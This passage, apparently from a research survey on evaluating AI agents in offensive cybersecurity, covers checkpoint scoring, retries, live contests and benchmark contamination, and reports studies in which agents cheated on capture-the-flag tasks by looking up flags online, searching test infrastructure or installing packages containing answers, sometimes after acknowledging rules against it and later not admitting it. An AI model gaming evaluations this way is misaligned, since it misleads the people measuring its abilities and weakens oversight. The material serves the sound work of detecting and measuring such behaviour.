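Checkpoints based on a single writeup can even rank a failure above a success. Suppose a task's writeup has six steps: find the website, find a flaw in it, recover a password, log in as an ordinary user, gain administrator rights and read the flag. Agent C finds the website but breaks in through a faulty backup service that already runs with administrator rights, then reads the flag. Agent D follows the writeup's route and gets stuck after logging in.

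| Checkpoint | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Find the website | Yes | Yes |
| Find the flaw in it | No | Yes |
| Recover a password | No | Yes |
| Log in as an ordinary user | No | Yes |
| Gain administrator rights | Yes | No |
| Read the flag | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **3/6 = 50%** | **4/6 = 67%** |

This risk is greatest when the checkpoints describe actions. Those in *AutoPenBench* (2024) describe commands that the agent must execute. A description can allow several tools, but an agent that doesn't need the step still loses the credit. DeepRed's checkpoints describe results, which helps, but agent C would still lose credit for never obtaining the password. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a writeup may describe only one of several routes, and they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route. They saw no alternative routes in the records they graded by hand.

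*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) uses eleven milestones that allow for parallel paths, since an attacker may find passwords at any stage. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state against all its checkpoints without requiring a fixed order. Neither approach fully solves agent C's problem, because C skipped steps instead of reordering them. The simplest remedy is to give full marks to any run that reaches the final goal, whatever its route, and use checkpoints only to score runs that don't reach it.

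That remedy is appropriate only if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can break in by any route. If the test measures whether the agent can exploit the website's flaw in particular, C's route shouldn't count as a success.

### When partial credit is worth having

Partial credit is most informative when pass rates are all close to zero and the checkpoints are difficult results that most successful runs need. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on investigating ten hacked machines and planning the repairs. No model found and fixed everything on any machine, so a strict pass/fail test would have given them all zero. Scoring with 280 checkpoints showed that the models found 75.4% of the detectable evidence of the intruders' files and activity, but only 58.8% of the evidence of persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker come back later.

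The same benchmark shows how partial credit can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 72.4%, but a machine with even one remaining way in is still open to attack. Likewise, an attacker who completes four out of five steps may gain nothing. Those four steps matter more if a person could complete the fifth, so the value of partial credit also depends on who would use the agent.

Checkpoints reward agents for work that doesn't bring them closer to solving the task when agents complete them about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. In CTFJudge's results, scores for efficiency, adaptability and exploitation method fell sharply in failed runs, but scores for reconnaissance and understanding the flaw changed little. An agent could therefore do well on a third of the index without getting much closer to the flag. ExploitBench's lowest level has a similar weakness, since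 every model reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. By contrast, gaining control outside the sandbox was a good sign that Mythos Preview could finish, since it ran its own code on 18 of the 21 flaws where it got that far.

Evaluators can make this comparison for each checkpoint once some runs have succeeded. If none have, as in DeepRed's preliminary tests, they have to rely on experts to judge which steps are real progress. Keeping the checkpoint score separate from the final result also helps keep a strong start from being mistaken for a solved task. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) separates the two during grading by scoring the record before bringing in the official pass/fail result.

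## What happens to scores when answers are judged during the run?

An evaluator can grade an answer as soon as the agent submits it or wait until the agent has stopped. Grading during the run, often called real-time judging, can raise a score a lot, but the term covers three changes to a test. The agent may learn that its answer was wrong and try again. It may get other help, such as a hint after a wrong answer or a fresh copy of a target it has broken. Or its score may depend on when it answers, as in a contest that gives more points for early solutions. A test can include any of these changes without the others, and they favour different agents. For example, extra tries help an agent whose first answer is often wrong, while points for speed help a fast one.

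### What extra tries are worth

Suppose an agent produces several candidate answers, each with an independent probability $p$ of being right. The chance that all of the first $k$ are wrong is $(1-p)^k$. If the grader checks every candidate and one success is enough, the agent passes with probability

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try independently has a probability $p = 0.2$ of being correct, an agent with five graded tries passes with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. An equally capable agent that can submit only one of its five candidates, and can't tell which are correct, passes 20% of the time.

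Real tries are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the pass rate. If $p$ is 0.4 on half the tasks and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.2, but five tries raise the pass rate to only 46%, because extra tries don't help on the impossible half. But an agent that has narrowed the answer to five strings can cross off each one the grader rejects, so it will pass by the fifth try.

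### Agents that can check their own answers

Extra graded tries add little if the agent can recognise a right answer by itself. Suppose the agent's own check never rejects a right answer but accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. The agent goes through up to five candidates and submits the first that passes. Each candidate passes the check with probability $a = p + (1-p)f$, and one that passes is right with probability $p/a$, so a single submission succeeds with probability

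$$\frac{p}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^5\right].$$

The table uses $p = 0.2$ again.

| Share of wrong answers the agent's check accepts | One ungraded submission | Five graded tries | Gain from grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% | 0 points |
| 10% | 58% | 67% | 10 points |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 34 points |
| 100% | 20% | 67% | 47 points |

Most capture-the-flag tasks belong near the top of the table. A flag usually has a known format and is hard to confuse with anything except a dummy like the one in MOTP. But some flags are harder to recognise. One task in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* asks the agent to find three users on a system, some of whom may be hidden or deleted, and to build the flag from their names. An agent that has found the wrong third user will produce a flag that looks correct.

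Repairs graded by hidden tests rank near the bottom. In SecProbe, the benchmark of planted flaws in software projects, the agent can run public tests of the project's normal functions, but the vulnerable project passes these before any repair. They can therefore show that a repair broke something, but not that it closed the security hole. The agent can also write its own attacks to test the repair, and the less closely these match the hidden ones, the more it would gain from a verdict.

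In *CyberBinGym*, the agent can recognise the flag it steals from a target, but it has more trouble confirming that an input triggers the intended flaw. *CyberBinGym* tests the input on hidden copies of the program with sanitizers, which stop a program at a memory error. The agent's own copies have no sanitizers, so an input that causes a memory error may appear to do nothing. Judging answers during the run would probably raise the score for triggering flaws more than the score for stealing flags.

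An agent can also use a second model call to check its work. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested an attack agent whose findings had to pass a check by a verifier model. A median of 47% of its reported findings were correct with the verifier, compared with 35% without it. These figures come from 20 runs on deliberately vulnerable targets, and a model labelled the findings, with human review still to come. But they suggest that an agent's own check can be useful while still being much less accurate than a reliable grader.

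The grader can be wrong too, and each extra try gives the agent another chance to benefit from a grading mistake. Suppose each repair has a 20% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. An agent that gets up to five tries and stops at the first pass ends with a true pass 55% of the time and a false pass 28% of the time, up from 10% with one try. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had experts review patches that had passed every automatic check. Of 53 such patches by the coding agent Claude Code, 20 were still wrong, and some of these stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

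### Retries as part of the threat

Evaluators have good reason to allow retries if real attackers can retry. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that attackers usually know when they have succeeded because they gain access or obtain hidden data, a signal the researchers call a strong verifier. Whether an attacker can then retry after a failure depends on the target. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can return to the starting point, as when reverse engineering a program on their own computer. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions, as when a login page locks an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues therefore allow $k$ complete attempts in the non-stateful setting and only one in the stateful setting.

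They tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. By default, they ran each task 12 times with up to 20 rounds of interaction per run, then calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. If $c$ out of $k_0$ runs succeeded on a task, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{k_0-c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the $k_0$ recorded runs all failed. If the agent solved a task in 3 of 12 runs, the task has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@5 of 84%.

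On 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF, which come from a competition for high-school students, the agent's pass@1 (the share of tasks solved in one attempt) was 0.58. Wei and colleagues then considered a hypothetical attacker with eight hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for less than $36. With that budget, the attacker could raise the score by more than 40%, from 0.58 to above 0.81. The same budget covers 33 attempts of 20 rounds or five attempts of 50 rounds. More attempts and longer attempts both helped, with diminishing returns. In long runs, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

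In the most effective method, the model read the record of each failed attempt and wrote itself a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The budget allowed at most 15 such attempts, fewer than half as many as plain repetition, but the results were better. A pass@k score from plain repetition treats attempts as independent, so it can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve by learning from each failure.

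In the stateful setting, the attacker has to improve the agent before the attack, for example by training it on practice tasks. Wei and colleagues found that this tends to take more computing, and that a small computing budget improves results more when the attacker can repeat the attack itself. They recommend assessing the two settings separately. The size of the gain comes from one older model on fairly easy tasks, so it shouldn't be applied to current models. Each attempt in the baseline can also include more than one submission, because in the algorithm they describe, a wrong flag doesn't end the attempt, which continues until the agent solves the task or runs out of rounds.

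Pass@k only makes sense as a measure of risk or usefulness if somebody can tell which attempt worked. An attacker who gets into a machine on the fifth try knows that it worked, but if an agent writes five patches and only one is right, a company still has to decide which to install. With pass@5 scored by hidden tests, that task would count as solved even if nobody outside the evaluation could identify the right patch.

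### How many answers the rules allow

The same benchmark can have different submission rules in different versions. In the original Cybench, the agent's first answer ends the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used the version for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, and allowed three submissions per run. If each answer independently had a probability $p = 0.2$ of being correct, that would raise the pass rate from 20% to 49%. The paper also averaged results over three runs of every task, which makes a score more precise but, unlike the extra submissions, doesn't raise it.

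3CB counts a task as solved if any of ten separate runs succeeds, so an agent with a 20% chance of success per run would be expected to solve 89% of such tasks. "Three attempts" or "ten attempts" in a paper can therefore mean extra answers within a run, repeated runs that the evaluator averages, or repeated runs of which only the best counts.

The limit on wrong answers can be hard to find because it may be set in the agent instead of the benchmark. Older Inspect documentation for Cybench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes a setting for this limit. The current documentation lists no such setting, but evaluators can still use an agent that has its own limit. For example, the sample capture-the-flag agent in the Inspect AI documentation allows three attempts. Two laboratories could therefore run the same version of Cybench with different limits.

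Until it was fixed in May 2026, Inspect Evals' 3CB code accidentally used each challenge's turn limit as its submission limit, so a challenge meant to stop after a certain number of actions instead allowed that many answers. The changelog doesn't give the effect on scores, but it would be largest on tasks where an agent can make plausible guesses, such as finding the three users.

A limit on submissions doesn't always limit the number of guesses. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, an answer counted as correct if the flag appeared anywhere in the submitted text. An agent could therefore put ten possible flags in one submission and pass if any of them was correct. This makes no difference for a long random flag, but it matters when the answer is one of a few names or numbers. Requiring an exact match would prevent agents from passing this way.

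Luo and colleagues' SecProbe is at the strict end because it allows no further repair after its single hidden grading. Putting its best pass rate, 28.3%, into the retry formula gives an 81% chance of passing within five graded repairs. The real figure would probably be much lower, because tasks vary in difficulty and an agent might keep making the same omission. A typical task has six distinct attack paths, all of which the agent must block to pass, and a bare "incorrect" wouldn't tell it which path was still open. Listing the open paths would help far more, but it would also do part of the agent's search.

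### Hints, crash reports and resets

Feedback of that second kind can change the task even if the agent never gets a final verdict. Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on Boss of the SOC, a contest in which players answer questions about an attack by searching a company's security logs. After each wrong answer, the agent learns that it was wrong, gets the next available hint and can try again. A later right answer earns the question's points minus a deduction for the hints.

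Which model came first depended on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97.8% of the questions correctly and earned 91.4% of the points, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96.8% correctly and earned 93.9% of the points. Hint penalties may explain much of this, but questions are also worth different amounts, so missing one valuable question can have the same effect. Recording whether the first answer was right would separate the two explanations.

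CyberGym, in which agents write inputs that trigger known flaws, gives a narrower signal. A server runs the agent's input and reports whether the program crashed. Wang, Shi and colleagues originally prompted agents to stop at the first crash. To pass, however, the input must also leave the patched version running, so an agent that follows the instruction may stop after triggering the wrong flaw, even with plenty of its budget left.

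*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) instead lets the agent test as many inputs as it likes but scores only the one file it declares as final. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) also scores only the final submission. If an agent finds three inputs that cause different crashes, it has to work out which one matches the description of the flaw. Counting all three would remove that decision and reward agents for submitting more.

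Counting everything makes sense when the goal is to find as many flaws as possible. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), the server reports whether an input caused a crash and how many distinct crashes the agent has found so far. After the session, a separate program reruns all the saved inputs and counts the distinct crashes it can reproduce. The running count still helps the agent, because it shows whether a crash is new or a repeat without the agent having to compare crashes itself.

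Withholding all feedback can make a long task unrealistic. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, points out that engineers normally test their work as they go, and that a task with only hidden tests may need excessively detailed instructions to compensate. Most of its tasks therefore include visible tests that the agent can run freely, with stricter hidden tests for the final score. A security benchmark could similarly let the agent check that a repaired service still works, while keeping the attacks hidden.

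Resets also help by making unreliable exploits usable, as in ExploitGym. An exploit that works one time in 50 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. The grader's verdict adds almost nothing here, because the agent can see whether the exploit worked.

### Entering many agents in one live contest

Live competitions judge answers in real time, and their unpublished tasks reduce the risk that agents will find or remember old solutions. But entering several agents under separate accounts would fill the public scoreboard with extra teams. If the agents share an account, the contest marks a task as solved for all of them as soon as one submits the flag.

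Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, deal with this by placing a proxy, a program that passes messages back and forth, between the agents and the contest's server:

1. An agent gets the task description and files through CTFusion, which downloads each file from the contest only once.
2. The agent works on the task in its own container and submits a flag to the proxy.
3. If no agent has solved the task yet, the proxy forwards a correct flag to the contest and records that it was right.
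4. If another agent has already solved it, the proxy checks the new flag itself, without contacting the contest.
5. Only the agent that submitted the flag learns the result. Every other agent still sees its own record of solved and unsolved tasks.

The agents appear in the contest as a single team that solves each task at most once, but each agent gets its own verdicts on its answers. The researchers used the system in five live contests in 2025. It works with CTFd, a contest-hosting platform used by at least 45 of the 192 online competitions they examined.

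The separation may not be perfect. Before the first solve, the proxy has no known flag to check against, so it presumably has to send every guess, right or wrong, to the contest's server. If the contest limits how often a team can guess, the agents share that limit, and one that guesses constantly could delay the others. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving each agent a small allowance of guesses. Local checking also depends on the correct flag staying the same.

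### When the score depends on time

A late start can lower an agent's rank even if it solves the same tasks. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in Hack The Box's AI vs Human CTF Challenge, a contest that partly ranked teams by speed. The researcher responsible started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude solved 19 of the 20 tasks and came 30th out of 161 teams, and fourth of the eight AI teams. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time and solved the tasks at the same speed.

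The eight lost places don't measure Claude's skill. Several copies of Claude also worked on different tasks at once, so its speed depended partly on how many copies Anthropic ran. Timing each solution from when the agent received the task would have removed the effect of the late start, but not the advantage of running in parallel.

Time sometimes belongs in the score because delay causes harm, as it does when a company's service is down. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes a contest in which agents attack each other's services while defending their own. An automatic check runs every 60 seconds. A team gains 13 points for each round in which its service works properly and loses five for each round in which it is down. If each check counts as a round, restoring a service ten minutes sooner is worth 180 points, almost as much as the 200 for stealing the most valuable kind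 of flag.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had more elaborate time rules. In its final in August 2025, automated systems from seven teams searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them over about 143 hours. Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), an input that proved a flaw existed was worth up to two points and a patch up to six. The scoring system multiplied these values by

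$$\tau = 0.5 + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}}.$$

A patch was therefore worth six points at the start of a challenge, 5.25 after a quarter of the time, and three at the deadline. Waiting until the halfway point reduced a patch's value by 25%. If nothing else mattered, that delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct patch by at least a third, for instance from 60% to 80%.

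The systems also got some verdicts during the round. They could ask whether a submission had passed its automatic checks, which for a patch covered building the software and testing its normal functions. But the organisers waited until after the deadline to judge whether a patch fixed the flaw, using attacks from all the teams as well as their own. Systems therefore could not use this verdict, the most important one, to improve their patches.

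To discourage guessing, AIxCC multiplied each team's points on a challenge by $1-(1-r)^4$, where $r$ is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 50% accuracy, a team lost about 6% of its points, and at 20%, it lost 41%. The rule reduces the reward for guessing but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a challenge has one flaw, and a system with no other points on that challenge can write patches that each have an independent 20% chance of fixing it. Ignoring the time rule, one patch earns 1.2 points on average. Five patches earn an average of 4.0 points without the accuracy rule and 2.4 with it, still twice as much as one patch.

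Zhang, Park and colleagues found that teams adapted to these rules. All seven submitted proofs of new flaws as soon as they had them, since correct duplicates didn't count against accuracy. They were more careful with patches. The three systems that could write patches for suspected flaws they hadn't managed to trigger all held these patches back: one for at least 45 minutes, one until half the time had passed, and one until 30 minutes before the deadline. The last system gave up nearly half the points for such a patch to reduce its risk.

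The accuracy rule decided second place. Before penalties, Theori's system had about 227 points and Trail of Bits' had 220. Only 32% of Theori's patches were accurate, so it lost 16.3 points and finished third. Even so, Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running, and several had serious failures. The final scores therefore combine skill, speed, caution and reliability, and the ranking doesn't show how much the time rule affected them.

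### Testing the timing of the verdict alone

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of when the agent receives the grader's verdict. The closest experiments vary whether the agent gets feedback, or where it comes from. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) asked a model to judge whether 32 programs had certain properties, with and without the raw output of an automatic checking tool. With the output, the average number of correct judgments rose from 12.7 to 22, but the number of incorrect ones also rose, from one to seven, because the model left far fewer cases undecided. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), agents could consult a verifier during the run, including on 50 CyberGym tasks, but the verifier was the same model as the agent, not the benchmark's grader.

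*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), which isn't about security, includes a condition that withholds the grader's outcome and score from the agent but still shows it error messages and the results of its own actions. A security benchmark could similarly compare runs with and without feedback during the run on whether the agent's answers are correct.

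The experiment needs two groups of runs with the same model, scaffold, tasks and budget. Agents in both groups may submit up to five answers and are told that one correct answer is enough. One group gets a verdict after each answer, while the other gets only confirmation of receipt, and the grader checks all of its answers after the run. Both groups have five tries that count, so any difference in their pass rates comes from knowing the verdict early.

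Agents in the group without verdicts should also mark one answer as their best. Suppose the marked answer is right on 20% of tasks, at least one of the five answers is right on 50%, and the group with verdicts passes 65%. The extra tries would then add 30 points and the early verdicts another 15. The usual comparison, between one ungraded submission and five graded ones, would show only the total of 45.

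To keep the comparison fair, the verdict should be only "correct" or "incorrect", because any more detail would give the agent a further hint. Submitting an answer shouldn't reset or change the target. The clock should stop during grading, since SecProbe's hidden grader can take up to ten minutes and five gradings could use 50 minutes of a two-hour run. For repair tasks, a second set of hidden tests should check the final patch in case the agent has used the verdicts to fit the first set.

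The tasks should include both flags and repairs. If self-checking matters as much as the simple model predicts, marking a best answer should lower the agent's score only slightly on flag tasks and much more on repair tasks. The experiment also has to be fairly large because, with pass rates near 50% and independent runs, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 14 percentage points for 100 tasks and 7 for 400.

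Evaluators who allowed three submissions can estimate how well the agent would do with only one by rescoring their existing runs on the first answer. This takes less work than running the agent again with a single submission, but it is less accurate. The estimate will probably be too low, because an agent that knows it has two more submissions may submit its first answer before checking it properly.

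## How do shortcuts, known answers and broken tasks distort scores?

A pass is evidence of skill only if the agent did the work and the task functioned as its designer intended. An agent can take a shortcut by finding the flag in a published solution, without breaking into anything. A model whose training data included the solution may pass partly from memory, a problem known as contamination. Both problems raise scores. Broken tasks can raise or lower them, because a faulty grader may pass agents that achieved nothing, while even a very skilled agent will fail a task that depends on a server that has gone offline.

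### Looking up the answer

In *Every Model Cheats*, published in July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often agents take shortcuts on Cybench and whether telling them not to makes a difference. They ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks, more than half of them in cryptography. Every model had the same scaffold, which included a shell, Python and web search tools, and the same limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

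Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule about looking up answers. The standard prompt asked for a legitimate solution and ruled out searching for the flag or solution, whether online or in the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. This made 1,518 runs, and the researchers audited all of them in four stages:

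1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the record of each run and classified the agent's actions.
2. A program searched every record for suspicious patterns, such as a web search that named the original contest. The researchers added this stage because the model tended to miss shortcuts in records of more than 100 messages, and the average record had about 111.
3. The model looked again at cases where the program had flagged something and it hadn't.
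4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked the less confident verdicts.

The audit counted an agent as cheating if it looked online for published solutions or flags, or searched the test's own infrastructure for the answer. It didn't count reading about a general technique as cheating, or reading the flag through a working exploit, which is how an agent is supposed to get it.

The researchers dropped 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without trying anything, leaving 1,495 runs. In the table, the clean solve rate is the share of tasks that agents passed with no sign of cheating.

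| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models attempted to cheat. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't pass any tasks either.

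The severe prompt cut cheating attempts by about three quarters, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. With the instructions, web lookups fell from 161 runs to 25, but searches of the test's infrastructure rose from 15 runs to 29 under the standard prompt and to 20 under the severe one.

### What the models could have solved anyway

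Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and clean solve rate to cheating. This is correct as a count of what the agents did, but the models may still have had the skill to solve those tasks, because an agent that looks up an answer doesn't show whether it could have found it by itself. The runs with instructions give some evidence of whether the agents could have.

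| Model | Baseline passes | Clean passes, baseline | Clean passes, standard | Clean passes, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes at baseline and 20 with the standard prompt. Across all models, the clean solve rate rose by about ten points, or roughly two thirds of the gap. The baseline pass rate therefore overstated what the models had demonstrated, but counting only clean solves at baseline underestimated what they could do.

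The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance, so the changes in the table for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are probably noise. The jump of 12 tasks for Opus 4.8 is too large to dismiss as noise. But even the clean passes may include solutions that the models remembered, because the tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024.

How to score a cheated pass depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the agent was supposed to follow the rules. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be should close the shortcut and rerun the task. In this study, counting cheated passes as failures made Opus 4.8 look much weaker than GPT-5.5 at baseline, although the two did about equally well when told not to cheat.

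### Why earlier audits found so much less

Earlier audits of Cybench suggested that cheating was rare. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations, and *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports a cheating rate of 0.3%. *Every Model Cheats* also cites the April 2026 Meerkat study, which found 3.4%, but the percentages measure different things.

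| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that resulted from cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes that used a public solution or overwrote the tests | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Passes with any sign of cheating | All 506 runs | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Attempts, successful or not | All 506 runs | 33.0% |

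The difference shrinks when the rates use the same denominator, but most of it remains. Dreadnode's rate is about 50 times CAISI's as a share of all runs and 11 times Meerkat's as a share of passes.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference from CAISI's figure. CAISI found only four Cybench passes that used an online solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The rest of its records came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which passed this way. Its average covers mostly older models, so it is a poor guide to how newer ones behave. CAISI's agents also had to reach the internet through shell commands and Python, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool.

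The reported rates also depend on how each study defined cheating. Hamin and Edelman counted a run only if cheating had produced the pass, and they describe their 0.3% as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the contest or the challenge, even if the agent found nothing useful, so some of their 78 cheated passes may be tasks that the agent solved by itself. Their 37.1% is the share of passes that an evaluator can't assume the agent earned without cheating, and the share that resulted from cheating may be lower.

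Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because its Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up flags or solutions, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. Under that definition, a lookup can count as cheating even if no rule forbade it, regardless of the agent's intentions. Intentions matter when judging whether the model can be trusted, and the runs with explicit rules are better evidence for that.

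The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets such rules for its cybersecurity tasks, and every model it checked still tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's study, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks at baseline, 30.4% with the standard prompt and 8.7% with the severe one. The tasks differ, but AISI's figure is within the range Dreadnode found for agents given rules.

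### Catching shortcuts

Evaluators have to look at what an agent did to tell whether it cheated, because asking it doesn't work well. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to attempts to cheat when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either.

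CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using several models to review transcripts for cheating. Each reviewer gets the record of the run, the score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, because capture-the-flag tasks hide flags in strange places and reviewers without the solution often mistook a proper one for a shortcut. CAISI also recommends starting with reviewers that report too many cases, because a person can discard false alarms but won't see the cases the reviewers miss.

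A deliberately impossible task is a more direct test, since any pass must come from a shortcut. *Every Model Cheats* describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, that uses impossible programming tasks. Stricter instructions reduced cheating on it from over 85% to as little as 1%. But a test with planted opportunities can detect only the shortcuts its designers thought of. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers many kinds of work, warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take those opportunities.

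### Old tasks and live contests

Watching the agent can reveal that it looked up a solution, but not that the model remembered one. Comparing scores on old tasks with scores on tasks not yet published is one way to look for contamination. Lee and colleagues did this with CTFusion, the system that connects agents to live contests through a proxy. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on five contests in 2025 and on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Agents had up to three attempts per task and a budget of about $3 per attempt.

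| Model | Scaffold | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| **Average** | | **6.3%** | **14.4%** |

All six combinations scored about twice as high on the old NYU tasks as on the live tasks. The NYU tasks come from contests held between 2017 and 2023, before each model's training data ends, and many have public solutions. The models may have seen those solutions in training, but the gap could also be because the live tasks were harder.

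To test this, Lee and colleagues compared the contests' weights on CTFtime, a site that tracks such competitions. They used the weights, which reflect participation, results and player votes, as a rough measure of difficulty. The live contests had a higher average weight (39.64 against 31.64), which could explain part of the gap. However, two heavily weighted contests, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, account for the whole difference. The other three live contests have weights just under 25, and the median is 24.7 for the live contests and 24.8 for the old ones.

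Those two contests can't explain the whole gap in scores. They supplied 68 of the 176 live tasks (a total inferred from the published percentages). If the agents had solved nothing in either contest but matched their NYU score on the remaining tasks, they would have scored 8.9% overall, still well above 6.3%.

This makes the rival explanation less likely but doesn't eliminate it. The weights are ratings of whole contests, not individual tasks, and they may not reflect a general rise in difficulty over the years. Matching old and live tasks by the share of human teams that solved them would be a better test. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say they can't separate the effects of difficulty from those of contamination.

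The researchers also told the agents not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With two of the models in D-CIPHER, the score on NYU CTF Bench fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 passes to 35 out of 360. The researchers take this as a sign that a significant part of the original score came from remembered solutions. But a model can't reliably ignore a remembered solution on request, and the instruction might also make it use less general security knowledge. The difference of 14 passes could also plausibly be due to chance.

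When Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, its average score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases of cheating in the records. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. In one run, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag. The gain amounts to 62 extra passes across the three models, so cheating could account for all of it.

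This experiment shows how many answers were available to any agent that looked for them. It doesn't show how often an agent would look on its own, because the prompt required the agent to begin with a web search, and the example plan for one category suggested researching "techniques and solutions".

Evaluators can't repeat a live contest later with a new model. Generating a new flag for every run is easier and makes a memorised or copied flag useless, but an agent can still remember or look up the method. Evaluators can also keep some tasks private, but then other laboratories can't check the results.

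### Tasks that don't work

Before running their comparison, Lee and colleagues had to deal with 26 apparently faulty tasks among the 210 they counted in NYU CTF Bench. Nine lacked the files needed to build their containers, seven depended on addresses that no longer worked or had existed only on the original network, and five had permanently lost essential files. They rebuilt at least ten of the 26.

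The other five tasks were not broken. They had fake flags, hidden files or odd error messages that seemed to be part of the original author's design, so the researchers left them alone. Repairing such a task could make it easier. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added decoys such as fake flags and misleading hints to web tasks without changing the real solution. Agents that still found the flag needed about 20 more turns.

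Wei and colleagues excluded ten of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks as unsolvable. Seven depended on contest servers that had shut down, one lacked a file, and two had flags that appeared only in an image, which the agent couldn't read. A model with vision might solve those two, so an evaluator who changes models has to check the exclusions again.

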